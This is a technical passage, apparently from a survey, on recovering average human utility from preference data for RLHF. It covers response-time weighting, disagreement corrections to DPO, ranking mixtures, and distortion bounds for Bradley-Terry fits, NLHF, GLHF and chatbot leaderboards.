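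A related problem is that forced choices can hide ties, as *What Does Disagreement Mean?* points out. Someone who habitually breaks ties the same way looks as certain as someone who cares a great deal. The method also assumes that everyone has the same κ. As with single choices, this assumption biases the direction of the mean only if careless people have different tastes from careful ones. Some evidence suggests they do. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

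### Using the time a person takes

People usually decide faster when they care more about the difference between two answers, so if a developer records how long each choice takes, even a single anonymous choice can carry information about the strength of the preference. Echenique and colleagues use a threshold model called the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate v, the person's utility gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches b (answer 1) or −b (answer 2).

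Besides the choice probability σ(2bv), the model predicts the average decision time, which is (b/v) tanh(bv). With b = 1, this average is 1 when v = 0, 0.76 when v = 1 and 0.33 when v = 3. For fixed v and b, the choice and the time are independent, so a slow decision is no more likely to be wrong than a fast one.

The aim is to find a weight w(t) such that z × w(t) averages to v, where z is 1 for a choice of answer 1 and −1 for answer 2. Since z averages tanh(bv) and is independent of the time, w(t) must average v/tanh(bv) for every v. Echenique and colleagues solve this condition with a Laplace transform and show that only one smooth function satisfies it:

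w(t) = Σ_j (c_j²/t − 1) exp(−c_j²/2t) / Σ_j (−1)ʲ c_j exp(−c_j²/2t),

where c_j = (2j + 1)b and j runs from 0 upward. For fast decisions this is close to b/t − 1/b. With b = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Time taken | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

The weight w(t) is large for fast choices and close to zero for slow ones. Because z × w(t) is an unbiased estimate of each person's utility gap, its average over people is an unbiased estimate of the mean gap, however utilities are distributed in the population. In a linear model, regressing z × w(t) on the feature differences x by ordinary least squares recovers the mean utility vector θ̄.

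The weight depends on b, which the developer has to estimate from the same times. The fastest responses contain the information, because evidence rarely reaches a distant threshold quickly. Let L(λ) be the average of exp(−λt), where λ is here just a number that the analyst chooses and not the KL penalty. When λ is large, only very short times contribute, and L(λ) is about C exp(−b√(2λ)) for some constant C. The ratio

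(log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ)

cancels C and approaches b. The remaining bias shrinks as 1/λ, but λ can grow only slowly with the sample or too few responses are fast enough to matter. The paper uses (log n)^1.5, which is 18 for 1,000 responses and 51 for a million. A thousand times as much data therefore removes only about two-thirds of that bias.

In simulations with b = 1.25, this method's error kept falling as the data grew, and having to estimate b reduced accuracy only moderately. The Bradley-Terry fit stopped improving. For example, when the utility gaps were spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.75, choices alone lead to an estimate of about 0.22 instead of the true mean of 0.25. This estimate is too small but still ranks the options correctly, so the test is milder than the 70/30 example.

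The real data are 13,793 choices by 98 people, from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues that offered a smaller sum today or $10 after a delay of up to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted weights on money and delay for each person and used the average as the target. They then drew anonymous samples and compared each method's estimated direction with the target. The Bradley-Terry fit leveled off at a cosine similarity of 0.993 to 0.994, an error of between six and seven degrees. The response-time method reached 0.998, or a little under four degrees, with 5,000 choices.

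This is encouraging, because real decisions follow the drift-diffusion model only roughly. But the standard fit was already close, there were only two features, and each option was just an amount and a date. The target also came from choices alone, so the experiment can't show whether response times measure how much people care in some deeper sense.

### When people are not equally cautious

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold b, which measures caution. Echenique and colleagues prove that if thresholds differ, the estimate of b converges to the lowest threshold in the population, because the least cautious people give the fastest responses.

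This error can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose half the population has a threshold of 1 and a utility gap of −0.5, and the other half has a threshold of 2 and a gap of 1. The average gap is 0.25, so answer 1 is better. With b set to 1, the method measures the first half correctly but treats the slower responses of the more cautious second half as signs of indifference. Numerical integration puts its estimate of the second half's gap at 0.14 instead of 1. The overall estimate is then −0.18, which has the wrong sign. Answer 1 wins 63% of the choices, so a developer who ignored response times would have ranked the pair correctly.

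If all thresholds lie in a narrow range, the error is small. Echenique and colleagues also suggest estimating a separate threshold for each task, interface or demographic group. Another option is to have the same person compare the same pair many times, which gives estimates of the log-odds of her choices and her average time. The log-odds equal 2bv and the average time is (b/v) tanh(bv), so together they determine b and v. For example, someone who picks answer 1 in 88% of comparisons and takes one unit of time on average has b = 1.15 and v = 0.87. A developer could collect repeats from a small share of annotators to check whether their thresholds are similar.

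*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes the stronger assumptions that everyone has a known threshold of ½ and that each type includes several annotators with the same utilities. Within a type, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/b, which is linear in the utility gap. But the developer has to know each annotator's type, because over a mixed population the ratio has the sign of the majority's choice and would get the 70/30 example wrong.

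### Reading time

Response times in chatbot comparisons include reading as well as deciding. At 240 words a minute, reading two 200-word answers takes about 100 seconds, while the final choice may take two or three. The weight is most sensitive to short times, so even a small error in subtracting the reading time could hide the differences in decision time.

Echenique and colleagues can handle a fixed delay that is the same for everyone, but their theory doesn't cover delays that vary between people. With a fixed delay, their usual estimate of b grows without limit as λ increases. They therefore combine L at three values of λ, which cancels the delay, and subtract an estimate of the delay from each recorded time.

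For longer answers, they propose adding a feature to x that absorbs the effect of length on the drift. This is unlikely to be enough, because drift pushes a person toward one answer or the other, whereas long answers take her more time to read whichever one she picks. The feature can capture a preference for longer answers, but not the extra reading time.

*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that response times can signal preference strength, and cites work in which they improved predictions in new choice tasks. It also warns that the relationship is complex. A developer could measure response times more cleanly by showing both answers first and starting the timer when the reader asks to choose. But the reader may have decided halfway through the second answer, and the recorded time would then not reflect how hard the decision was.

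### Two labels from the same person

A developer can also learn something from knowing that two labels came from the same annotator, without any repeats or timing. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate how much people disagree, and then correct DPO for it. If the average utility gap is m and the variance of people's gaps is V, a Taylor expansion gives

win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V.

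When m is positive, σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement lowers the win rate toward one half. DPO leaves out the second term, so its estimate of the mean utility gap is too low. For example, if half the population has a gap of 2 and half has a gap of 0, answer 1 wins 69% of choices. DPO then estimates a gap of 0.80, while the corrected version estimates 1.01, close to the true mean of 1.

They prove that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimizes an average loss over the data, can recover V from anonymous labels. When each person's labels are linked, they train a second model to predict whether the same person would pick a given answer in each of two comparisons. Applying this model to the same comparison twice gives the variance of people's choice probabilities, and dividing that variance by σ′(m)² gives an estimate of V. A person's two labels can be for different prompts, so nobody has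 to judge the same pair twice.

In their simulation with answers arranged in a circle, the corrected version favored the outer groups' answers, as the best policy does. Making the correction stronger than the theory prescribes brought the policy even closer to the best one.

But the correction is only approximate, and it can increase the error in a lopsided population. In the 70/30 example, it moves the inferred gap from 0.10 to 0.17, further from the true mean of −0.2. It widens the gap between two answers people disagree about but normally doesn't change which one wins, because the variance measures how much people differ, not which side feels more strongly. When many answers are ranked, it can still change which one ranks first, because it widens some gaps more than others.

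### When every group labels every pair

Suppose the developer knows all the types of people, the types are equally common, and one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the developer can then recover the average utility gap exactly from the unanimous votes. If there are n types with utility gaps u₁ to u_n, the probability that all of them pick answer 1 is the product of the σ(u_i), and the probability that all pick answer 2 is the product of the σ(−u_i). Since σ(u)/σ(−u) = eᵘ, the odds of a unanimous vote for answer 1 over one for answer 2 are exp(u₁ + … + u_n). Unanimous votes therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose utility gap is n times the average, and the developer can train on them with DPO by multiplying DPO's reward gap by n.

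Keeping only unanimous votes discards a great deal of data. The 70/30 example can be treated as ten types, seven with a gap of 1 and three with a gap of −3, with one person of each type on every panel. Answer 2, which has the higher average utility, wins 88% of unanimous votes, but only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous. Ten people chosen at random wouldn't work instead, because the probability that they all pick answer 1 depends only on the overall win rate.

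Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, any direct loss that leads to the best policy with unlimited data must ignore every split vote, meaning every vote on which the types disagree. A loss is direct if it depends on the two answers only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give them. Roughly, this is because a policy implies only the average reward gap for each pair. The odds between the two unanimous votes depend only on that average, but the odds between a split vote and its opposite depend on which types have which gaps.

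The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the average to relabel the data before running DPO. This uses every vote, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type.

In the earlier test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, training on unanimous votes raised DPO's agreement with the average utility from 67.4% to 71.7% of test pairs. But the researchers redrew each pair's votes until the three types agreed, so no pair was discarded. The result therefore shows the benefit of a consistent loss without the drawback that the theorem describes.

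### Rankings and taste groups

An annotator who ranks three or more answers gives several linked comparisons in one record. The usual model of rankings is Plackett-Luce, in which the person picks a favorite with probability proportional to exp(utility), then picks the next from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. With two answers, it is the Bradley-Terry model.

Rankings, like the choices among three answers described earlier, can reveal two opposed camps that pairwise choices do not. Suppose answers A, B and C have two, one and zero units of detail, and half the population has a weight of 2 on detail while the other half has a weight of −2. The ranking A, B, C and its reverse would then each occur 38% of the time, compared with 17% if everyone were indifferent.

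Chidambaram and colleagues use results from econometrics to show that binary comparisons can't identify people's underlying preferences when each person gives only a limited number, even with infinitely many people. Rankings of three or more answers can identify these preferences, even if the rankings are incomplete. Their algorithm, an expectation-maximization version of DPO, trains a language model for each type of person and then combines the models into the regret-limiting policy mentioned earlier, so it doesn't ultimately aim to maximize the average reward.

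A second result appears to conflict with this one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, adapt an older theorem to show that a mixture of g groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2g − 1 or fewer answers. Two groups would therefore need rankings of at least four. In their example, half the people rank four answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. If the halves instead ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, each ranking of any three answers would be just as common as before. Only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

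This is probably because the theorem treats each group's score for each answer as a separate number, while the econometric models use features to link answers to one another. Linear features made the same difference for pairwise choices.

The average utility can sometimes be learned even when the groups can't be identified. In the four-answer example, if each place in a ranking is worth a fixed amount of utility, all four answers have the same average utility in both populations. The mixture approach involves identifying the groups, which is more than learning the average requires.

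When rankings are too short, Li and colleagues lengthen them by generating extra answers with the base model and placing these below the ones that annotators ranked. They prove that the mixture becomes identifiable if there are at least as many extra answers as groups and the scores meet some conditions. But the proof takes the probabilities of rankings over the enlarged set as known, and no annotator has compared the extra answers with anything, so the added information comes from the assumption that people would rank them last. In a check with trained ranking models, about 81% of the generated answers scored below the existing ones.

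They also fit the groups by expectation-maximization. Averaged over tests on the UltraFeedback and PERSONA datasets, their method improved the accuracy of assigning rankings to groups by 43.7% and of predicting rankings by 15.2%, compared with a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. The "groups" in UltraFeedback are criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so the results there show that the method can separate standards of judgment, but not that it can find groups of people.

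### What each method asks of a data collector

| Extra data | Links between labels | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated comparisons | Within one pair | Independent repeats, equal noise, no extreme preferences | More annotator time, ideally spread over days |
| Response times | None | Same threshold for everyone, reading time removed | A timer and a controlled interface |
| Two labels by one person | Between the two labels | Disagreement that is mild or balanced | A second model, and only an approximate correction |
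| A vote from every type | Each annotator's type | A complete list of equally common types | Most votes discarded, or one reward model per type |
| Rankings of three or more | None beyond the ranking | Linear features, or few groups | More answers to read per task |

None of these methods requires names, and most don't require a lasting identifier. If each person repeats a comparison a fixed number of times, the developer needs only the number of times she picked answer 1 and can then delete the link between her answers. For the DPO correction, the developer could group each annotator's labels in pairs and give each pair a new random code, so that nobody could assemble an annotator's full history. PRISM and Community Alignment already link more labels than the correction needs, while HH links none.

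Panels that include every type are the most intrusive, because someone has to decide which types exist and ask annotators which one they belong to. If the types are political or religious, a leak could harm people who only agreed to compare chatbot answers. Response times seem to be the most private option because they require no link, unless a developer corrects for unequal caution by estimating a threshold for each demographic group. The dataset then has to record every annotator's group.

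## How much average utility a trained policy loses

Most developers have only anonymous single choices, and they train models on them anyway. The loss in average utility depends on the errors in the reward and on how far training moves the policy.

### What a policy needs from the reward

With a KL penalty λ, the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/λ), so only the ratio r/λ matters. In a linear model, a reward vector that points in the same direction as the mean utility vector θ̄ gives average utility multiplied by some positive number c, plus a constant that has no effect. Training on this reward with penalty λ therefore gives the same policy as training on average utility with penalty λ/c. By trying different values of λ, a developer can reach every policy that someone who knew θ̄ could reach. The sign estimator doesn't recover the length of θ̄, but the only consequence is that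 the developer doesn't know in advance which λ to use.

An error in the direction does cost something. Suppose the features of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with covariance S. Training on the vector θ̂ moves their mean by Sθ̂/λ, which raises average utility by θ̄ᵀSθ̂/λ at a KL divergence of θ̂ᵀSθ̂/(2λ²). For a fixed divergence K, the gain is

√(2K) × θ̄ᵀSθ̂ / √(θ̂ᵀSθ̂).

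Dividing this gain by the largest possible gain, √(2K) × √(θ̄ᵀSθ̄), gives the correlation between the reward and average utility across the reference policy's answers. A reward with a correlation of 0.9 therefore achieves 90% of the largest possible gain.

This lets us roughly convert the digital-twin results into lost utility. Two normal variables with correlation ρ rank a random pair differently with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The standard fit misranks 11.6% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, and the sign estimator misranks 8.2%, which corresponds to 0.97. A policy trained on the standard fit would therefore lose about 7% of the possible gain, and one trained on the sign estimator would lose about 3%. With 12 times the variance in tastes, the losses would be about 16% and 6%. These figures assume that the reference policy's answers vary in the same way as the answers in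 the experiment.

### When only the order is right

If utilities aren't linear, a reward can rank every answer correctly and still differ from average utility in more than scale. This difference matters only with a KL penalty, because without one the best policy always gives the top answer.

Suppose answers A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the reference policy almost never gives A. One reward equals average utility. The other scores the answers 1, 0.1 and 0, which ranks them in the same order. The table uses a separate λ for each reward so that both trained policies have a KL divergence of 0.5.

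| Policy | A | B | C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.46 |
| Trained on 1, 0.9, 0 | 2.6% | 92.8% | 4.6% | 0.86 |
| Trained on 1, 0.1, 0 | 21.8% | 45.9% | 32.3% | 0.63 |

The second reward scores B only slightly above C, so training uses up the allowed divergence making a rare answer more common and achieves less than half of the possible gain. But a reward that ranks the answers correctly can't make the policy worse than the reference, because training on it always moves probability from answers with lower average utility to answers with higher.

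In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. This uses only the reward's ordering of the answers, so both rewards above give the same result. With n = 4, average utility is 0.85 at a KL divergence of 0.47, which is close to the best policy in the table. But if the true average utilities were 1, 0.1 and 0, best-of-4 would achieve only 0.13, while a policy with a divergence of 0.5 could achieve 0.26. A developer can't tell from the ordering alone which of these situations applies. Best-of-n also requires generating n answers for each one shown.

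Reinforcement learning and DPO both depend on the sizes of the rewards. Gölz and colleagues show that the two methods give the same policy for the same λ even when people's utilities differ, so DPO has the same errors in reward size as the standard fit. Disagreement between people shrinks the fitted reward gaps, so both methods move too little probability between answers that people disagree about. A version of DPO that used only the signs of choices would not determine how much the policy changes, so the developer would have to set that separately, for example with a KL limit.

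The sizes of the gaps can also be wrong in different ways for different prompts. If a reward doubles the gaps between answers to medical questions but leaves the gaps for other questions unchanged, training behaves as if λ were half as large for medical questions.

When the learned reward ranks the answers in the wrong order, a weaker penalty increases the loss. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimization can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability. In the earlier 70/30 example, the standard fit gives answer 1 a reward 0.10 higher than the other answer's, although its average utility is 0.2 lower. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives answer 1 in 53% of cases with λ = 1 and in 89% with λ = 0.05.

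### Distortion

Distortion measures the loss in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1. For a given population, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a method delivers with unlimited data. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, so a distortion of 1 means the method loses no average utility in any population. If KL divergence is limited, they compare the method with the best policy within the same limit.

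Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the choice sharpness κ is the log-odds that someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. If people pick the answer worth 0 in 1% of these choices, κ is log(99), or about 4.6.

The ratio depends on where zero utility is set, which choices don't determine. In the earlier population where every pair looked tied, the ratio was 2.53, but the difference in average utility was only 0.015. The same construction can also produce large differences. With κ = 5, if the majority values the other answers at 0.35 instead of 0.01, a minority of 42% keeps every pair tied, and the average utilities are 0.42 and 0.20.

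### The inequality behind the bounds

The upper bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove all come from one inequality, which they call the linearization lemma. The win rate isn't a linear function of utility, but it lies between two linear functions. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ κ(Lu − ℓv),

where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ is its average slope between 0 and κ. Since σ flattens out, ℓ is smaller than L.

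If u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most κL(u − v). Replacing L with the smaller ℓ in front of v gives the right side, which is at least as large. If u is less than v, the curve lies below the straight line joining its values at −κ and 0, so the left side is at most κℓ(u − v). Replacing ℓ with the larger L in front of u gives the right side again.

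Because the right side is linear, averaging over people replaces u and v with average utilities:

win rate of answer 1 − ½ ≤ κ(L ū₁ − ℓ ū₂).

If answer 1 wins at least half of the choices, the left side isn't negative, so ū₁ is at least (ℓ/L)ū₂. The ratio L/ℓ is the factor

D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is 2.53 for κ = 5. An answer that wins a majority against another therefore has at least 1/D of its average utility, or 39% when κ = 5.

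This also gives a guarantee for the sign estimator without assuming symmetry. If the reward is flexible enough and the data covers every pair, the estimator's top answer is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so its distortion in those populations is at most D. When majority preferences form a cycle, each answer in the estimator's ranking beats or ties the next one down, because otherwise swapping the two would increase the number of correct predictions. The guarantee weakens by another factor of D for each step down the ranking.

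### Bounds for the standard fit

D is also a lower bound for every method when each person makes one comparison, as the population of tied pairs shows. For large κ, D is close to κ/2.

Without a KL limit, the standard fit leads to a policy that always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D². Let û be the average utility of the Borda winner, u* that of the best answer, and ū that of a random answer from the data. Averaging the inequality over the alternatives gives

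Borda score of the winner − ½ ≤ κ(Lû − ℓū),

Borda score of the best answer − ½ ≥ κ(ℓu* − Lū).

The winner has the higher score, so Lû + (L − ℓ)ū ≥ ℓu*. Borda scores average one half, so the winner's score is at least one half, and the first line then gives ū ≤ Dû. Substituting Dû for ū gives u* ≤ D²û. D is squared because the proof uses the inequality twice.

They also construct populations in which the standard fit does worse than D. The table gives the resulting range for its worst case.

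| κ | Best guarantee of any method (D) | Standard fit, at least | Standard fit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

As κ grows, the lower bound approaches κ and the upper bound approaches κ²/4.

The construction has three answers, and almost every comparison in the data involves answer b. With κ = 5, two minorities, each about 2% of the population, value answer a highly, but only one of them values b. Everyone else slightly prefers c. Answers a and b tie, and c narrowly beats b, so c has the highest Borda score. But the average utility of a is about 3.5 times that of c, and a would win 50.9% of direct comparisons with c. The standard fit ranks c first because the data contains so few comparisons between a and c.

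These guarantees are possible because people's choices are noisy. When people always choose the answer they prefer, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even the best voting rules have a distortion that grows with the number of answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids this growth by instead assuming linear utilities with nonnegative weights and features. Its bounds depend on the number of features, so adding a copy of an existing answer doesn't weaken them.

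The bounds for the standard fit also assume that the reward model can give each answer any score, which a linear reward model can't do. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that, for a broad class of convex losses including cross-entropy, a linear model fitted to some populations ranks one answer above another that everyone prefers. Average utility always ranks the unanimously preferred answer higher. The linear model can get such a pair wrong because it uses the same weights for every pair, and the weights that fit the comparisons best overall may not fit that one.

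### How a KL limit can make the loss exponential

When the policy has to stay close to the reference policy, the standard fit's worst-case loss grows exponentially with κ. The policy may be unable to choose the best answer overall, and the loss then depends on how well the reward ranks the answers it can still choose.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with three kinds of answers. The table shows their construction for κ = 10.

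| | Utility to the minority (0.045%) | Utility to the majority | Average utility | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.035% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 | 0.050% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 | – |

Answer c beats answers a and b almost every time. Answer b does slightly better than answer a against c, because the minority always picks b over c but is indifferent between a and c. If almost all the comparisons involve c, the fit gives b a reward about 0.35 higher than a's, even though people would choose a over b 73% of the time in a direct comparison.

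The reference policy gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c. A KL limit of log 2, or 0.69, is just enough to move all the probability to either a or b, but raising the probability of c by a useful amount would require a far larger limit. Training on the fitted reward therefore moves nearly all the probability to b, although moving it to a would give 220 times as much average utility. With the paper's group sizes, the ratio of a's average utility to b's is 3 for κ = 5 and 16 for κ = 7.

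The policy's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed κ if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can then skew the fitted rewards without limit.

### Mismatch between the data and the reference policy

In the exponential example, almost all the data has to be about an answer the model would never give. By a rough calculation for κ = 10, the loss exceeds a factor of 150 only if the reference probability of c is about e^(−160) or lower.

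Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates extreme fitted rewards before training the policy. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order κB, up to logarithmic factors. In the example above, B is about 160, so a loss of 150 is within this bound.

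If the comparison data comes from the reference policy itself, the distortion is only of order κ, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. In the example, nearly all comparisons would then be between a and b, and the fit would correctly rank a above b. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives three conditions for this result: the two answers in each comparison must be independent draws from the reference policy, κ must be at least 1, and the number of comparisons must be unlimited.

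According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF without mismatch can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which still allows a loss that grows in proportion to κ, but the result does remove the most alarming objection to the standard method. A developer can meet the no-mismatch condition by sampling the answers for comparison from the model about to be trained. Training an open model on an old public dataset such as HH, whose answers came from other models, doesn't meet the condition. Neither does creating one answer by editing the other, because the two are then not independent.

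### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a vote. It does this without fitting a reward.

NLHF finds an equilibrium policy for a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces an answer, a random person picks between the two answers, and the player whose answer wins gets a point from the other. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee a positive average score. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every alternative.

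With a fixed set of answers and no KL limit, this policy is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Halpern and colleagues trace to Kreweras and Fishburn. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. If majorities form a cycle, it randomizes among the answers. Suppose A beats B in 60% of choices, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. The lottery then picks A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%, which makes it tie against each of the three answers. A language model has too many possible answers for developers to solve the game directly, so they approach the equilibrium by training the model against earlier versions of itself.

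Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF has a distortion of at most D, the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. The proof takes one application of the linearization lemma. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. The lemma then gives

0 ≤ κ(L × average utility of the NLHF policy − ℓ × average utility of the best policy),

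so the best policy is at most D times as good. If people pick the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, this factor is 2.34. Developers usually apply a KL penalty instead of a limit, and the guarantee then covers every policy whose KL divergence is no larger than that of the trained policy.

The data distribution doesn't appear in this argument, because NLHF uses each pair's win rate directly instead of fitting one score per answer to all the pairs. In the exponential example, it would use the fact that a beats b, however rarely that pair appears. But it has to estimate that win rate from data, and the guarantee for finite data weakens when some pairs are rare. The theory also treats one prompt at a time. In practice, a developer would have to predict most win rates from comparisons of other answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in those predictions.

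### A worst-case guarantee and ordinary populations

NLHF has the best worst case, but the standard fit gives higher average utility for some populations. Suppose 55 people value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, while 45 people value them at 0, 1 and 0.5, and everyone always chooses the option they value more. A wins 55% of comparisons against B and 55% against C, so NLHF always gives A, whose average utility is 0.55. B has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to C, so the standard fit leads to B, whose average utility is 0.945.

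The rankings are the same as in the earlier example with 55 and 45 people, where the standard fit was wrong and the majority was right. Only the strengths of the preferences differ. An answer's Borda score is higher when it beats other answers widely, which is sometimes a good sign that few people strongly dislike it.

In the 70/30 example, NLHF selects the answer with the lower average utility, as do the standard fit and the sign estimator. It also gives a Condorcet winner all the probability even if 49% of people prefer something else. Kim and colleagues designed their proportional method as an alternative to both NLHF and RLHF for this kind of disagreement.

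### Guarantees for groups

A policy can do well for the population and badly for some of the groups in it. Brodkey and colleagues address this with GLHF, a method that can give different groups different policies. A user might belong to several groups, such as parents and people over 60, so training a separate policy for each group wouldn't settle which policy that user should get.

GLHF maintains one policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies of all their groups. Each comparison updates every group the person belongs to. It also changes the groups' weights so that no group's own policy keeps outperforming the mixture for that group's members. With enough data, the distortion within every group is at most D, compared with the best single policy for that group. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion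 to the size of the smallest group.

They also prove a stronger guarantee for groups whose members mostly agree. Let R be the average utility that members would get if each received their favorite answer, minus the average utility of the best single policy for the group. With unlimited data, the loss is at most (D − 1)R. Suppose the best single policy gives a group an average utility of 0.80 and individual favorites would give 0.85. With κ = 5, the group then gets at least 0.72, whereas the general guarantee is 0.32. The same argument applies to NLHF if we treat the whole population as one group. The worst case therefore occurs only when no single policy comes close to giving most people what they want.

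One experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities and simulated a single noise-free choice per person. With a KL limit of 0.5, the distortion for the worst-off of six overlapping groups averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF, compared with 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. NLHF raised average utility in the population but lowered it for several groups.

In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The figures were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for random choice, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. With noisier choices (κ = 4), the coffee figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF, while the theoretical guarantee for GLHF is 2.07.

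These losses are far smaller than the worst case, but the experiments covered only four coffees and six answers, while a chatbot's output is open-ended. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and the main comparisons don't include standard RLHF. The experiments therefore don't show how much average utility a deployed reward model loses. Measuring that would require people's utilities for the model's answers, from ratings or enough repeated choices, and a policy trained on those utilities for comparison.

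### Leaderboards

The results without a KL limit also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, as Gölz and colleagues described it in 2025, fits a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes and ranks language models by the fitted scores. Here, a language model's average utility is its average usefulness across users and the tasks they bring. If the two models in each comparison are sampled independently, the ranking follows the Borda score, so the guarantees for the standard fit apply. With κ = 5, the most useful model on the list is, in the worst case, between 3.5 and 6.4 times as useful on average as the top-ranked one.

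However, Arena doesn't sample pairs independently. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, and the loss has no upper limit when sampling is correlated. Adding close copies of an answer can also change the standard fit's rewards for the other answers, as Halpern and colleagues explain. On a leaderboard, a company that enters several versions of one model changes which opponents the other models face. This can reverse the order of two other models, as a change in the third answer's share of the data did in an earlier example.

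Gölz and colleagues suggest studying maximal lotteries and the Copeland rule as alternatives. The Copeland rule ranks models by how many others they beat in majority contests, so it doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, provided there is enough data to identify each majority. If there are no ties, a Copeland winner either beats any given rival or beats some other model that beats that rival. By the linearization lemma, its distortion is therefore at most D², which matches the upper bound for Borda but holds for any sampling scheme. Maximal lotteries have a better guarantee of D and don't change when an exact copy of a model is added, although a slightly different copy can affect them. When there is no Condorcet winner, they give probabilities instead of a single best model, which is less convenient for a leaderboard.

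The typical loss may be far smaller than the worst case, since single comparisons were enough to rank five models correctly in Aiyer and Shao's test with Arena votes. But that test covered only differences between topics, not between users.
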